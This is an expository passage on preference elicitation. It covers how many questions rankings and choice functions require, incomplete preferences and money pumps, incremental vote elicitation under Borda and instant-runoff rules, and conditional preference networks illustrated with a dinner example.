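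To describe such people, we need a choice function, which lists the object chosen from each menu. Five objects form ten menus of two, ten of three, five of four and one of five. If the agent can choose anything from each menu, the number of choice functions is

2^10 × 3^10 × 4^5 × 5 ≈ 3.1 × 10^11,

whereas there are only 120 strict rankings. To identify one choice function among them all takes at least 39 yes-or-no answers, compared with seven for a ranking. With ten objects, there are 1,013 menus containing a real choice, and the number of choice functions has 690 digits. With twenty, there are more than a million menus, although 62 answers could in principle be enough for a ranking.

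The number of possible menus grows exponentially with the number of objects, even if the objects are not combinations of attributes. The problem is much worse when they are, because just ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 objects, and the number of possible menus of those objects has 309 digits.

One way to impose some order on the agent's choices is to let her use several rankings. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2001), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings are needed if the choice from each menu must be the top available object in at least one of them. For five objects, four are always enough. Let E be an object that she doesn't choose from the full menu, and let the four rankings have A, B, C and D in turn at the top and E second. When she chooses A, B, C or D, that object is at the top of one of the rankings. When she chooses E, at least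 one of the others is missing from the menu, so E is the top available object in the ranking headed by the missing one.

This alone saves no questions, because the elicitor still has to find out which ranking goes with which menu. It helps if the menus fall into a few recognisable groups. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler suggest that a menu may convey information about the objects on it, with one ranking for each group of menus. Two rankings would be enough for the guest, one for bowls with one apple and one for bowls with more. The elicitor could also redescribe the objects, as Maurice did with his holidays, and treat the last apple in a bowl as a different alternative from an apple that is one of two. But if she does this for every menu, five objects become 80 alternatives, and she can no longer infer anything about the other menus from a choice from one.

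Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, measured how much a single consistent ranking helps an observer predict an agent's choices. He used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard from statistical learning theory, in which the observer sees randomly drawn menus and the agent's pick from each. After enough examples, the observer should, with high probability, be able to predict all but a small fraction of the agent's choices from further menus drawn in the same way. Kalai proved that for choices based on a ranking of N objects, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to N. No class of choice functions that treats all objects alike is easier to learn.

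The reason is easiest to see if every menu is a pair. Any five of the ten pairs of A, B, C, D and E contain a closed loop, such as A–B, B–C and C–A, and a ranking rules out circular answers around that loop. So at most four pairs can be answered in every possible combination (N − 1 pairs for N objects), and this number largely determines how many examples a learner needs. If the agent's choices can vary freely with the menu, all 26 menus of two or more objects can be answered in every combination, so seeing her choices from 25 of them doesn't help predict her choice from the last.

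Kalai's result makes precise the claim that preferences only need to settle the choices that arise, which here means choices from the menus likely to be drawn. The observer can be wrong about the rest, so a constant multiple of N examples is enough, while the full ranking takes about N log2 N questions. The guarantee no longer holds if different menus become likely, for instance because a popular brand disappears.

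Groups are harder to predict. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studied small committees whose members each rank the alternatives and vote on pairs of them. He found cases in which an observer can't predict any decision with certainty from past ones, although approximate prediction is still possible. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* describes a similar problem with gambles. Models that relax expected utility are more flexible and therefore more prone to overfitting, so they can match the observed choices and still predict new ones badly.

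### Comparisons nobody has made and comparisons nobody can make

Five objects already give infinitely many alternatives if the agent must also rank lotteries, such as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B. The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires such a complete ranking. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes his remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Aumann thought the other axioms misdescribe people too, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some comparisons involve hypothetical situations that people will never face, and they may feel unable to answer honestly. Others are too complex for people to have any intuition about.

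Aumann's milder example is a man who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, he prefers the lottery. There should be a break-even point somewhere in between, but he won't say where, and it is hard to see why he should have to.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that much of utility theory holds even when preferences are incomplete. There is still a utility function that gives x a higher number than y whenever the agent prefers x to y. A higher number doesn't always indicate a preference, because the function also gives different numbers to some pairs on which she has no preference. Many such functions fit her preferences, and she can choose the available option with the highest number under any one of them. She will never prefer another available option to the one she chose,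 because that option would have had a higher number. So an elicitor who needs only a defensible choice can stop long before the preferences are complete.

The objection about situations one will never face is strongest when we can identify those situations in advance, as with the cook's impossible omelettes. It is weaker for two ketchups at the bottom of a ranking, because nobody knows which brands shops will still sell next year.

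Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, go further and argue that completeness can't be an obligation. Nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, and a person can do only finitely many computations in a lifetime, while there are infinitely many possible outcomes to rank. They don't expect this to persuade defenders of the orthodox theory. A person who values only money can rank infinitely many sums by the rule that more is better, so the argument works only against a requirement to rank outcomes for which she has no such rule.

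Where she has no rule, the gaps in her ranking are not all alike. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff sort them into three kinds by how they can be resolved:

- A uniquely resolvable gap has one possible answer, which the person can find by reflection or by getting more information. Most shoppers could rank two unfamiliar ketchups after tasting them.
- A multiply resolvable gap could be filled in several ways, and nothing about the person settles in advance which it will be.
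- An irresolvable gap, such as the one between the pyramids and the giant panda, usually arises because the alternatives have advantages that she cannot put on one scale. Another of their examples is the death of one friend against the deaths of two acquaintances.

Asking about the ketchup uncovers an answer that already exists. Where several answers were possible, asking helps to create one, so a different order of questions might have produced a different ranking. Where no answer exists, a questionnaire that requires one will record a preference the person doesn't have.

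Some economists would say that the ketchup shopper has no gap in her preferences. As the *Notre Dame* reviewer explains, on the usual theory of revealed preference she already prefers D to C if she would rank it higher after tasting both. Her ranking is complete, but she doesn't know all of it. The reviewer thinks this view can account for the effort of comparing just as well as Hansson's, by treating it as effort spent discovering preferences instead of forming them. The difference hardly matters to the elicitor, who has to ask the same questions either way. It matters more for the other two kinds of gap, where there may be no preference to discover.

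Bales and colleagues have a test that distinguishes a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Someone can't choose between bowling and a picnic, and then learns that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more than she thought. If she had valued the two equally, she should now go bowling. If she still can't choose, she didn't value them equally. But the test doesn't show why she has a gap, and she may just lack information. A ten-cent discount on one of two ketchups she has never tasted wouldn't settle her choice between them, but tasting both might.

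The kind of gap can also change what she should choose. In an example of Lederman's, a consumer would like one more apple and one more orange. She has no preference about giving up two oranges for four apples, or about giving up two apples for four oranges. Someone then offers her a coin toss to decide which of the two trades she makes. On average the toss gains her an apple and an orange, which she wants, but she prefers neither trade to keeping what she has.

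Suppose she does have an exchange rate between apples and oranges but hasn't worked it out, and that the value of fruit adds up. Then she should accept the toss without finding the rate, because an average gain of one apple and one orange is good whatever the rate is. That argument doesn't apply if there is no rate. In that case, Lederman thinks it plausible that she should not prefer the toss, because she does not prefer either of its outcomes to what she has. He proves that the principle behind this judgment conflicts with standard axioms when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of alternatives, and he gives up the independence axiom to keep the principle.

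### A sure loss over several choices

The proof that every pair needs ranking assumed that preferences can't guide a choice between X and Y without ranking them. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) uses a more permissive standard, which lets an agent choose any object on the menu unless she prefers another one there. If X and Y are unranked, she may take either. A transitive preference relation that leaves some pairs unranked then still allows at least one choice from every finite menu. Completeness therefore makes an agent decisive but isn't needed for consistency.

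According to Blume and colleagues, defenders of completeness often reply that people do make choices in the end. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) take this reply seriously, though they accept that preferences usually start out incomplete. They point out that if a theory covers only well-reasoned preferences, the decisions that fill the gaps may not even be transitive. So they use two relations. The first contains the preferences that the agent could defend to any reasonable person, and it can have gaps. The second describes what she would choose. It is complete, but its preferences need only be ones that nobody can convince her are wrong.

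Bales and colleagues describe how careless choices in the gaps can cost money. An agent has no preference between A and B, nor between A and B+, which is a slightly improved version of B. She does prefer B+ to B, and would pay ten cents for the improvement. She starts with A and accepts the following swaps:

1. A for B, which is permissible because she has no preference between them.
2. B for B+, for which she pays ten cents.
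3. B+ for A, which is again permissible.

She now has A again and is ten cents poorer, and nothing stops her from repeating the trades. Her preferences allow this loss but don't require it, since she could just as well have refused to swap A for B. Someone with circular strict preferences would want to pay at every step.

If she simply hasn't compared A and B yet, she can do so when the swap comes up. If she finds that A is better, she refuses the first swap. If she finds that B is better or that the two are equal, then B+ is better than A, so she refuses the third swap and keeps B+. She needs only one extra comparison, and she had no reason to make it before anyone offered her a trade.

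She can still avoid the loss if A and B can't be compared. Bales and colleagues mention proposals that she make a plan and stick to it, or take her past choices into account. For example, she could refuse any swap that leaves her with something worse than what she held earlier. She would then reject the third swap, because A minus ten cents is worse than the A she began with. This rule requires her to remember what she has owned, but not to rank A against B.

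In both cases she deals with the gaps as she reaches them, so the work grows with the number of choices she faces, not with the number of pairs. But a careless early choice can restrict her later choices. If she swaps A for B on a whim and then pays ten cents for B+, under her rule she can't go back to A unless someone makes up the ten cents.

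## Electing a winner from partly known rankings

Someone choosing for herself can leave a gap in her preferences until a choice depends on it. In an election, whether a voter's gap matters also depends on the other voters' ballots. Many voting rules require a complete ranking from every voter, but often the same candidate would win however the voters filled in the missing parts.

Suppose Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe are electing one of four candidates by the Borda count, which gives a candidate three points for each first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last. Ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first. So far the voters have said this much:

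- Xenia ranks A first and B second.
- Yusuf ranks A first.
- Zoe ranks B first.

There are 72 ways to complete these rankings. A candidate who wins in at least one completion is a possible winner, and one who wins in all of them is a necessary winner. A will get between 6 and 8 points and B between 5 and 7, while C and D can't get more than 5. So only A and B are possible winners, and neither is a necessary winner yet.

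B wins only if Yusuf puts her second and Zoe puts A last. This depends on four comparisons, Yusuf's of B with C and with D, and Zoe's of A with C and with D. If Yusuf prefers C or D to B, or Zoe prefers A to C or D, then A wins. Suppose Zoe says she prefers A to C. Then A has at least 7 points and B at most 7, so A wins, if necessary on the tie-break, even though six of the 18 comparisons (six for each voter) are still missing.

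Zoe could not have known that this comparison mattered. If Yusuf had already said that he prefers C to B, A would have won whatever Zoe thought of C. Her comparison of C with D is irrelevant here, but it would have decided the election if Xenia had ranked the candidates C, D, A, B and Yusuf had ranked them D, C, A, B. What to ask one voter therefore depends on what the others have already revealed, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) point out in *Vote Elicitation*. Savage's cook could dismiss impossible omelettes using only what she knew about eggs, but a voter filling in a paper ballot can't tell which comparisons are safe to skip, so she must either rank everyone or risk leaving out the one that decides the result.

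### Asking about the largest possible loss

An elicitor who can go back and forth between voters does not have this problem, but she has to decide whom to ask next. According to Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing which voters to ask is NP-hard for Borda and several other rules, even for an elicitor who can predict every ballot. (No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.)

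Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, use a shortcut based on how wrong the elicitor could be if she stopped now:

1. For each candidate, find the most points by which she could trail the true winner in any completion. This is her maximum regret.
2. Provisionally elect the candidate with the smallest maximum regret.
3. If that regret is small enough, stop. Otherwise, find the rival who could lead her by the most, ask the question that could reduce this lead the most, and start again.

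Before Zoe's answer, the calculation for our election looks like this:

| Candidate | Rival who could lead her by the most | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 3 |
| C | A | 8 |
| D | A | 8 |

Borda points add up voter by voter, so the elicitor can work out the worst case for each ballot separately instead of going through all 72 completions. If she elects A, B might turn out to be the one who should have won. Xenia's ballot puts B one point behind A, Yusuf's puts B at least one point behind, and Zoe's puts B at most three points ahead, so B can beat A by at most one point overall.

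Further answers from Xenia can't reduce this lead, but an answer from either Yusuf or Zoe could reduce it by a point, so the elicitor can ask either one. In general, if a voter hasn't compared the provisional winner with the rival, the elicitor asks for that comparison. Otherwise, the elicitor asks about a third candidate who might widen or narrow the gap between those two. When the regret reaches zero, no completion of the rankings gives any candidate more points than the provisional winner, though another candidate may tie with her.

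The method can provisionally elect someone who has no chance of being the true winner. Lu and Boutilier give an example in which every voter approves of her top two candidates. With 41 voters, one candidate is certain to get exactly 20 approvals, and one of two others must get at least 21, but nobody knows which. The sure loser would finish at most 11 approvals behind the winner, while either of the others could finish 21 behind, so the method chooses the sure loser. Lu and Boutilier see no problem with this, and it may be the sensible choice for a group that has to decide immediately, but an election officer would find it hard to defend.

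The tests of the method used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and 3,662 ballots from Dublin North in the 2002 Irish election, each ranking all 12 candidates. A program answered the questions from these rankings, and the voting rule was Borda. The table gives the average number of answers per voter before the winner was certain.

| Method | Sushi, comparisons | Dublin, comparisons | Sushi, next favourites | Dublin, next favourites |
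|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | 11.82 | 18.57 | 3.40 | 5.47 |
| Most new information | 20.64 | 31.82 | 4.18 | 6.91 |
| Random questions | 20.63 | 31.22 | 5.50 | 8.38 |
| Full ranking | 25 | 33 | 9 | 11 |

With comparisons, the regret method needed 47% of the questions required for a full ranking of the sushi and 56% of those required for the Dublin candidates. These shares are relative to 25 and 33 questions, the worst case for a standard sorting method. Relative to the lower bounds of 22 and 29 questions, they are 54% and 64%. The method in the second row picks the comparison that will reveal the most about a voter's ranking, whether or not it bears on the result, and it did no better than asking at random. The regret method saved questions by asking about the candidates who could still win.

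If the group will accept an approximate winner, it can stop much earlier. In Dublin, the maximum regret fell to 18% of its starting value after 5.82 comparisons per voter. But with 12 candidates, the regret starts at 11 points per voter, so at 18% the true winner could still rank two places above the provisional one on the average ballot. The actual loss may well be zero, but the elicitor can't know that from the comparisons made so far.

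The Dublin voters were also unusual, because only 8% of the 43,942 ballots ranked all 12 candidates. In artificial elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates, the method needed more questions when voters agreed less, and it needed nearly the full rankings when their preferences were random. The longer version of the paper, *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (2020), repeats the sushi and Dublin figures but uses 100 artificial elections for each level of agreement instead of 10.

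The method also needs patient voters, because the elicitor chooses each question after hearing the last answer. In the sushi election, 11.82 comparisons per voter add up to 59,100 consecutive questions, which would take nearly a week at ten seconds each. Asking for next favourites reduces this to 17,000 questions. The "most new information" method for next favourites asks everyone for a first choice, then everyone for a second, and so on. It needs less than one extra answer per voter and would finish the sushi election in about five rounds, so it seems much more practical for most real groups.

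### Candidates on a line

If the elicitor knows that voters' preferences are single-peaked along a given line of candidates, even full rankings take few questions. Conitzer's method first finds a voter's favourite by asking her to compare two neighbouring candidates in the middle of the line. If she prefers the one on the right, her favourite must be that candidate or someone further right, so each such answer halves the number of candidates who could be her favourite. Her second choice must be next to her favourite, and one more question settles which side. Every later question places one more candidate, and the last candidate needs none.

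For m candidates, this takes at most m − 2 + log2 m questions, with the logarithm rounded up. That is 14 questions for 12 candidates, compared with 33 for sorting, and 1,032 questions for 1,024 candidates, compared with 9,217 for sorting. No method can do much better, because distinguishing the 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings takes at least m − 1 yes-or-no answers.

The conditions are that all voters see the candidates in the same order along the line, that the elicitor knows this order, and that nobody has ties. Conitzer relaxes the second condition. If the elicitor knows one voter's full ranking but not the line, she can get any other voter's ranking with at most 4m − 6 questions, where m is the number of candidates. She has to get the first voter's ranking by ordinary sorting, since any single ranking is single-peaked on some line. The guarantee doesn't help in small elections. With 12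 candidates it allows 42 questions, more than ordinary sorting needs, and it only becomes better at about 26 candidates.

Conitzer warns that voters who also care about how likeable the candidates are may not have single-peaked preferences. The elicitor can check a finished ranking of m candidates by asking the voter to compare each candidate with the next one down, which takes m − 1 more questions. If the check fails, the elicitor has to start again with another method.

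To find just the winner, she may need far less. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median favourite beats every other candidate head to head. A candidate who does this is a Condorcet winner, and some voting rules always elect one. The elicitor then needs only each voter's favourite, which takes four questions with 12 candidates and ten with 1,024. (Borda can elect someone else, so this shortcut doesn't work for every rule.)

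*Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) studies a model with several issues instead of one line. The elicitor knows the candidates' positions but only a range for each voter's position on each issue. A candidate is a possible winner if some choice of positions within the ranges would elect her. Describing a voter takes two numbers per issue, so five issues take ten numbers, even with a thousand candidates. However, the elicitor has to assume that distance on those issues explains the voters' rankings.

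### How much voters must communicate

Without such assumptions, how much voters have to reveal depends heavily on the voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked out how many bits voters must send in the worst case, even if the elicitor asks the best possible questions. For Borda with n voters and m candidates, the total is of the order of nm log m, the same order as sending the full rankings. This is consistent with the savings on sushi, because a total of the same order can still be half as large.

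Their bounds left a gap for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers her votes to each supporter's next choice. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (De Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) closed the gap by proving that a simple procedure from the earlier paper is close to the best possible. The elicitor asks everyone for a favourite, and after each elimination asks only the eliminated candidate's supporters for their next choice. When j candidates remain, at most 1/j of the voters support the weakest. With 12 candidates, the average voter therefore names at most 1 + 1/12 + 1/11 + … + 1/3, or about 2.6, of them.

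Their proof that no procedure can do much better uses a large family of elections that all have the same winner. For any two of them, some mixture of ballots from both elects someone else. If voters gave the same answers in two of these elections, they would also give those answers in every mixture of the two, because each voter's answers depend only on her own ballot and on what has already been said. The elicitor would then declare the wrong winner in some mixture. The answers must therefore differ between any two elections in the family, so the number of bits needed is at least the logarithm of the family's size.

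A member of the family with six voters and three candidates shows how little it takes to change the result:

- Two voters put A first, two put B first, and all four have C second.
- The last two put C first, and one of them has A second and the other B.
- With ties again going to the earlier letter, C goes out first, then B, and A wins.
- If one of B's supporters had put C first instead, B would have gone out first, her remaining vote would have gone to C, and C would have won.

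The difference between rules becomes dramatic when the candidates are combinations. The table compares an ordinary election with a vote on every combination of 20 yes-or-no issues. The figures for the last two rules are only orders of magnitude. (Bucklin elects the candidate who needs the fewest places to be near the top of a majority's rankings.)

| Rule | Growth per voter | Bits, 12 candidates | Bits, 20 issues |
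|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (favourite only) | log m | 4 | 20 |
| Instant runoff | (log m)^2 | about 10 | about 280 |
| Bucklin | m | tens | a million |
| Borda | m log m | tens | 20 million |

So a group can choose a rule for which the number of bits each voter sends doesn't explode. But a voter naming her favourite of a million combinations may have to think a great deal first, even though she sends only 20 bits. With a thousand voters, it is quite possible that no two name the same combination, which is one reason ballots usually put issues to voters separately.

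De Panafieu and colleagues accept that voters in a large political election won't stay online to answer follow-up questions. They recommend their procedure for small or low-stakes votes. When preferences are single-peaked, the procedure needs even less information from voters, because each follow-up only has to establish whether a voter's next choice is to the left or right of the eliminated candidate.

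An elicitor who wants a guarantee can't save much by leaving out voters. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves this in a setting where voters and candidates have positions in a space and the best candidate has the smallest total distance from the voters. It shows that, with n voters, a method without random choices needs at least n/2 bits in the worst case to guarantee a total distance at most three times the smallest. Suppose the elicitor has heard from fewer than half of the voters and elects W. Those voters may be almost exactly midway between W and a rival, while all the others are right beside the rival. W's total distance is then more than three times the rival's.

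However, Lu and Boutilier describe work by Lee and colleagues in which a method that makes random choices has a high probability of electing a nearly best candidate under Borda, using a number of comparisons that doesn't grow with the number of voters.

### Knowing when to stop

In the example with Zoe, it was easy to see that A had won. Walsh shows that recognizing a winner can be very hard, and that the difficulty depends on how the elicitor asks. His example is a knockout in which A meets B, the winner meets C, and the winner of that match meets D. Votes have different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting.

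In his construction, every unfinished ballot already has A above C, and D will win the knockout unless C does. C would lose to A, so C can win only if B first beats A and C then beats B. The known ballots are balanced so that B needs at least half the weight of the unfinished ballots to beat A, and C needs at least half to beat B. No unfinished ballot can help with both, because a ballot with C above B and B above A would have C above A. So C can win only if the unfinished ballots can be split into two groups of equal weight.

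Sixty unfinished ballots can be divided into two groups in more than 10^17 ways, and no known method can quickly find out, for every set of weights, whether any of these divisions gives the two groups equal total weight. If the elicitor instead asks each voter for a whole ranking before moving to the next, she can always tell quickly whether the election is over, but she asks for comparisons she doesn't need.

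For Borda, the check is easy with either kind of question. Walsh also lists it as easy for Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head victories. But Lu and Boutilier cite a result by Xia and Conitzer showing that the check is hard for Copeland when the elicitor may know any set of comparisons from each voter. For instant runoff, the check is hard even with whole, equally weighted ballots if the number of candidates is unlimited. Pini, Rossi and colleagues show in *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (2010) that even a good approximation to the set of possible winners is hard to compute under this rule.

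This matters less than it seems to, because the instant-runoff procedure never has to check whether the result is already inevitable. It carries out the count and stops when someone has a majority. Voters may answer a few questions after the result has become inevitable, but the bound of 2.6 names per voter already includes these. Pini and colleagues add that problems hard in the worst case may be easy in practice.

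An elicitor can also make progress by ruling candidates out. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) examines when partial results between pairs of candidates prove that someone can't win. One of the rules it covers is maximin, which judges each candidate by their worst head-to-head result. Under that rule, the elicitor can't rule out a candidate without knowing that a majority prefers some particular rival. Comparisons scattered across many rivals aren't enough, so it is better to concentrate the questions on one strong opponent.

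These methods mostly assume that a voter could supply any missing comparison if asked. Pini and colleagues also allow a voter to say that two candidates are incomparable. If Zoe said that A and C were incomparable, the Borda count couldn't give A a definite number of points from her ballot. The elicitor would have to make her choose or use a rule that allows incomparable candidates. One such rule, the Pareto rule, ranks one candidate above another only if at least one voter prefers the first and every other voter agrees or is indifferent, so it often leaves several winners.

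## A dinner described by conditional preferences

The café's points system in the first section gave a customer green tea with milk because the points for milk didn't depend on the drink. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, avoids this by letting her ranking of one attribute's values depend on the values of others. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) describe how to use such a network to compare alternatives and find the best one.

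Lukasiewicz and Malizia illustrate it with a dinner. The diner prefers meat to fish, red wine with meat, and white wine with fish. Her network has an arrow from the main course to the wine, because the main course affects which wine she wants. The main course is then called a parent of the wine. Each attribute also has a table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values:

| Attribute | When the main course is | She prefers |
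|---|---|---|
| Main course | (no parent) | meat to fish |
| Wine | meat | red to white |
| Wine | fish | white to red |

Each row applies "other things equal". The first means that she prefers meat to fish if the wine is the same, whichever wine it is. So the three rows directly compare only dinners that differ in one attribute, but transitivity gives the rest of the ranking:

1. meat with red
2. meat with white
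3. fish with white
4. fish with red

Three answers have ranked all four dinners, whereas an unrestricted ranking of four alternatives needs at least five.

Fish with the right wine ranks below meat with the wrong one. This follows from the first row, since she would choose meat even if the restaurant had only white wine. Another diner might think the wrong wine ruins a meal, and prefer fish if there is only white. This second diner's choice of main course depends on the wine and her choice of wine depends on the main course, so the arrows form a circle. Her network ranks both well-matched dinners above both badly matched ones, but doesn't rank meat with red against fish with white. Preferences like hers are common enough to matter, but most of the convenient results about CP-nets don't cover them, because those results require an acyclic network, one whose arrows form no circles.

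### How the tables grow

With ten yes-or-no attributes, each depending only on the one before, the first attribute needs one row and the other nine need two each. These 19 rows describe preferences over 1,024 alternatives. If each row takes one ten-second question, the interview lasts about three minutes instead of the day needed for a full ranking.

An attribute with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k rows, because a CP-net, as Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, define it, has exactly one row for every combination of parent values. The saving disappears as the number of parents grows:

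| Each attribute depends on | Rows, 10 attributes | Rows, 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 20 |
| the one before | 19 | 39 |
| the three before | 63 | 143 |
| all earlier ones | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

A single attribute can account for most of the rows. If nineteen attributes are independent but the twentieth depends on all of them, the twentieth's table has 524,288 rows. A formula can replace a long table, but only if the dependence has a simple pattern. In an example from *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), an attribute's preferred value depends only on whether its two parents match, so two lines replace four rows.

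The elicitor also has to know which attributes the arrows connect. If she knows only the order of ten attributes, she could ask the diner about each of the 45 possible arrows ("Does the wine you want ever depend on the main course?"). If the diner forgets a dependence, the network will be shorter than it should be and will misrepresent the diner's preferences.

### Finding the best dinner

Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, describe the usual procedure for finding the best alternative in an acyclic network:

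1. Take an attribute with no parents and give it its preferred value.
2. Take any attribute whose parents all have values, look up the matching row, and give it the preferred value in that row.
3. Repeat until every attribute has a value.

For the dinner, this gives meat and then red wine. The procedure is fast because it never has to revisit a choice. The wine can't affect the choice of main course, since no arrow points to the main course.

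The result is better than every other dinner. Starting from any other dinner, we can go through the attributes in the same order, changing each to its preferred value if it doesn't have it already. Every change is an improvement, and the last one produces the dinner the procedure found.

An elicitor who bases each question on the diner's earlier answers needs only one question per attribute, because once the diner has chosen meat, it doesn't matter which wine she would want with fish. The ten-attribute chain therefore takes ten questions, compared with 1,023 for a knockout among all 1,024 alternatives.

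The procedure also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the diner has fish and therefore white wine. Li and colleagues use the procedure in negotiations. In one example, a research group is choosing a standard computer, and the operating system a member wants depends on the processor. After the group has settled some of the issues, each negotiator uses the procedure to work out the best agreement still possible.

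### Comparing two dinners

The dinner could also have a last course, with the diner preferring cheese after red wine and fruit after white. The network would then have five rows, and there would be eight possible dinners.

Is meat, red wine and fruit better than fish, red wine and cheese? The first has the better main course, but cheese suits red wine better than fruit does. This looks like a trade-off that the network can't settle. However, she can get from the second dinner to the first through a series of improvements:

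1. Change red wine to white, because she is having fish.
2. Change cheese to fruit, because the wine is now white.
3. Change fish to meat.
4. Change white wine back to red, because she is now having meat.

By transitivity, the dinner with meat is better. In a CP-net, one alternative is better than another exactly when a chain of such improving changes leads from the worse to the better. The chain can change a feature and later change it back, as this one does with the wine.

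Dinners can be compared with a shortcut in this kind of network, where the attributes form a single line and each preference reverses when the previous attribute changes. We count a disappointment for every attribute that doesn't have the value she prefers given the one before it. Improving an attribute removes its disappointment but reverses her preference over the next attribute, which gains a disappointment if it had none and loses the one it had otherwise. Disappointments can therefore only move towards the end of the line or disappear. So one dinner is better than another exactly when its running total of disappointments is never higher at any point along the line. Meat, red wine and fruit has running totals of 0, 0 and 1, so it is better than fish, red wine and cheese, which has 1, 2 and 2.

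No such shortcut is known for networks in general. Lukasiewicz and Malizia collect the results for yes-or-no attributes, and add one of their own:

| Network | Deciding whether one alternative is better than another |
|---|---|
| The arrows form a tree or polytree (no loops, even ignoring their direction) | polynomial time |
| Acyclic, with the number of paths between any two attributes bounded by a polynomial in the network's size | NP-complete |
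| Acyclic, with no limit on paths | NP-hard, but not known to be in NP |
| Circles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and anyone given the right evidence for a "yes" answer can check that evidence quickly. For the second class, the evidence is a reasonably short chain of changes, which can be hard to find. Earlier work had proved that the problem is NP-hard even with at most one path from any attribute to another and at most six parents per attribute. Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that it remains NP-hard with at most three parents. They list the exact complexity for attributes with more than two values as an open question.

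PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proved the result for networks with circles by translating planning problems into comparisons. A planner looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal, much as the elicitor looks for a chain of changes leading from one dinner to another. It is equally hard to tell whether such a network is consistent, meaning that it makes no alternative better than itself.

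The elicitor can often avoid the hard question. To choose between two alternatives in an acyclic network, she goes through the attributes, parents before children, until she finds one on which the alternatives differ. She picks the alternative with the preferred value there, and the other can't be better. An attribute with no parents can change only towards its preferred value and never back, so no chain between two alternatives that agree on it can change it. The same then applies to each later attribute up to the first difference, which can also change only towards its preferred value.

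With one such pass per comparison, she can go through any menu and find an alternative that nothing else on it beats. She still may not know whether it is better than the others or merely unranked against them. This hardly matters for a single diner, but it matters to a group that wants to know whether most of its members prefer one dinner to another. Lukasiewicz and Malizia show that deciding whether a majority does is NP-complete even for the second class in the table.

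### Pairs left unranked

The network for the three-course dinner ranks 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. It does not rank the dinner of meat, white wine and cheese against the dinner of fish, white wine and fruit. The first has the better main course, but the second has the better last course.

The gaps are much larger with more attributes. With ten attributes in a line of the same kind, the network ranks 351,692 of the 523,776 pairs, or about two-thirds. If the ten attributes are independent, one alternative is better than another only if it is at least as good on every attribute, and the network ranks 58,025 pairs, or 11%. A network in which each attribute depends on all the earlier ones can rank every pair if its 1,023 rows follow the right pattern. So the short networks are short partly because they leave so many pairs unranked.

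Most of the missing preferences are trade-offs. In an example from Fargier and Mengin, someone planning a holiday prefers city 3 to city 1, and prefers flying to driving if she leaves now. These preferences imply that she would rather fly to city 3 than drive to city 1, but they don't determine whether she would rather fly to city 1 or drive to city 3. To record that preference, she needs a statement that compares options differing in both city and transport. An extension called TCP-nets lets her record that one attribute is more important than another. With enough statements about several attributes at once, she could record any preference relation, but she might have to list it pair by pair, and answering questions about it becomes PSPACE-hard in general.

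The comparisons in the rows of a CP-net are also easier for the diner than the ones left out. Shubatt and Yang (2024) develop a theory in which options are easier to compare when they have similar features and when one comes closer to beating the other on every feature. The two alternatives in each row differ in only one feature. The elicitor can therefore expect fairly reliable answers, but the diner most needs help with the comparisons she leaves out.

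The diner may still have an answer for many of the unranked pairs. Ordinary CP-nets also can't record a tie between two values, so a diner who doesn't care which wine she gets has to rank one above the other.

### Lexicographic and additive rankings

Two other compact representations can rank every pair. A lexicographic ranking compares alternatives on the most important attribute first, and on the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words. An additive ranking adds up points, as the café did. The table compares both with the simplest CP-net that can represent the wine preference, again for ten yes-or-no attributes.

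| | CP-net in a line | Lexicographic, fixed order | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 19 rows | order of importance and ten preferred values | ten weights |
| Ranks every pair | no | yes | yes, perhaps with ties |
| Comparing two alternatives | one pass | stop at the first difference | add up two totals |
| Can the wine depend on the main course? | yes | no | no |
| Can small advantages outweigh a big one? | leaves such pairs unranked or puts the earlier attribute first | no | yes |

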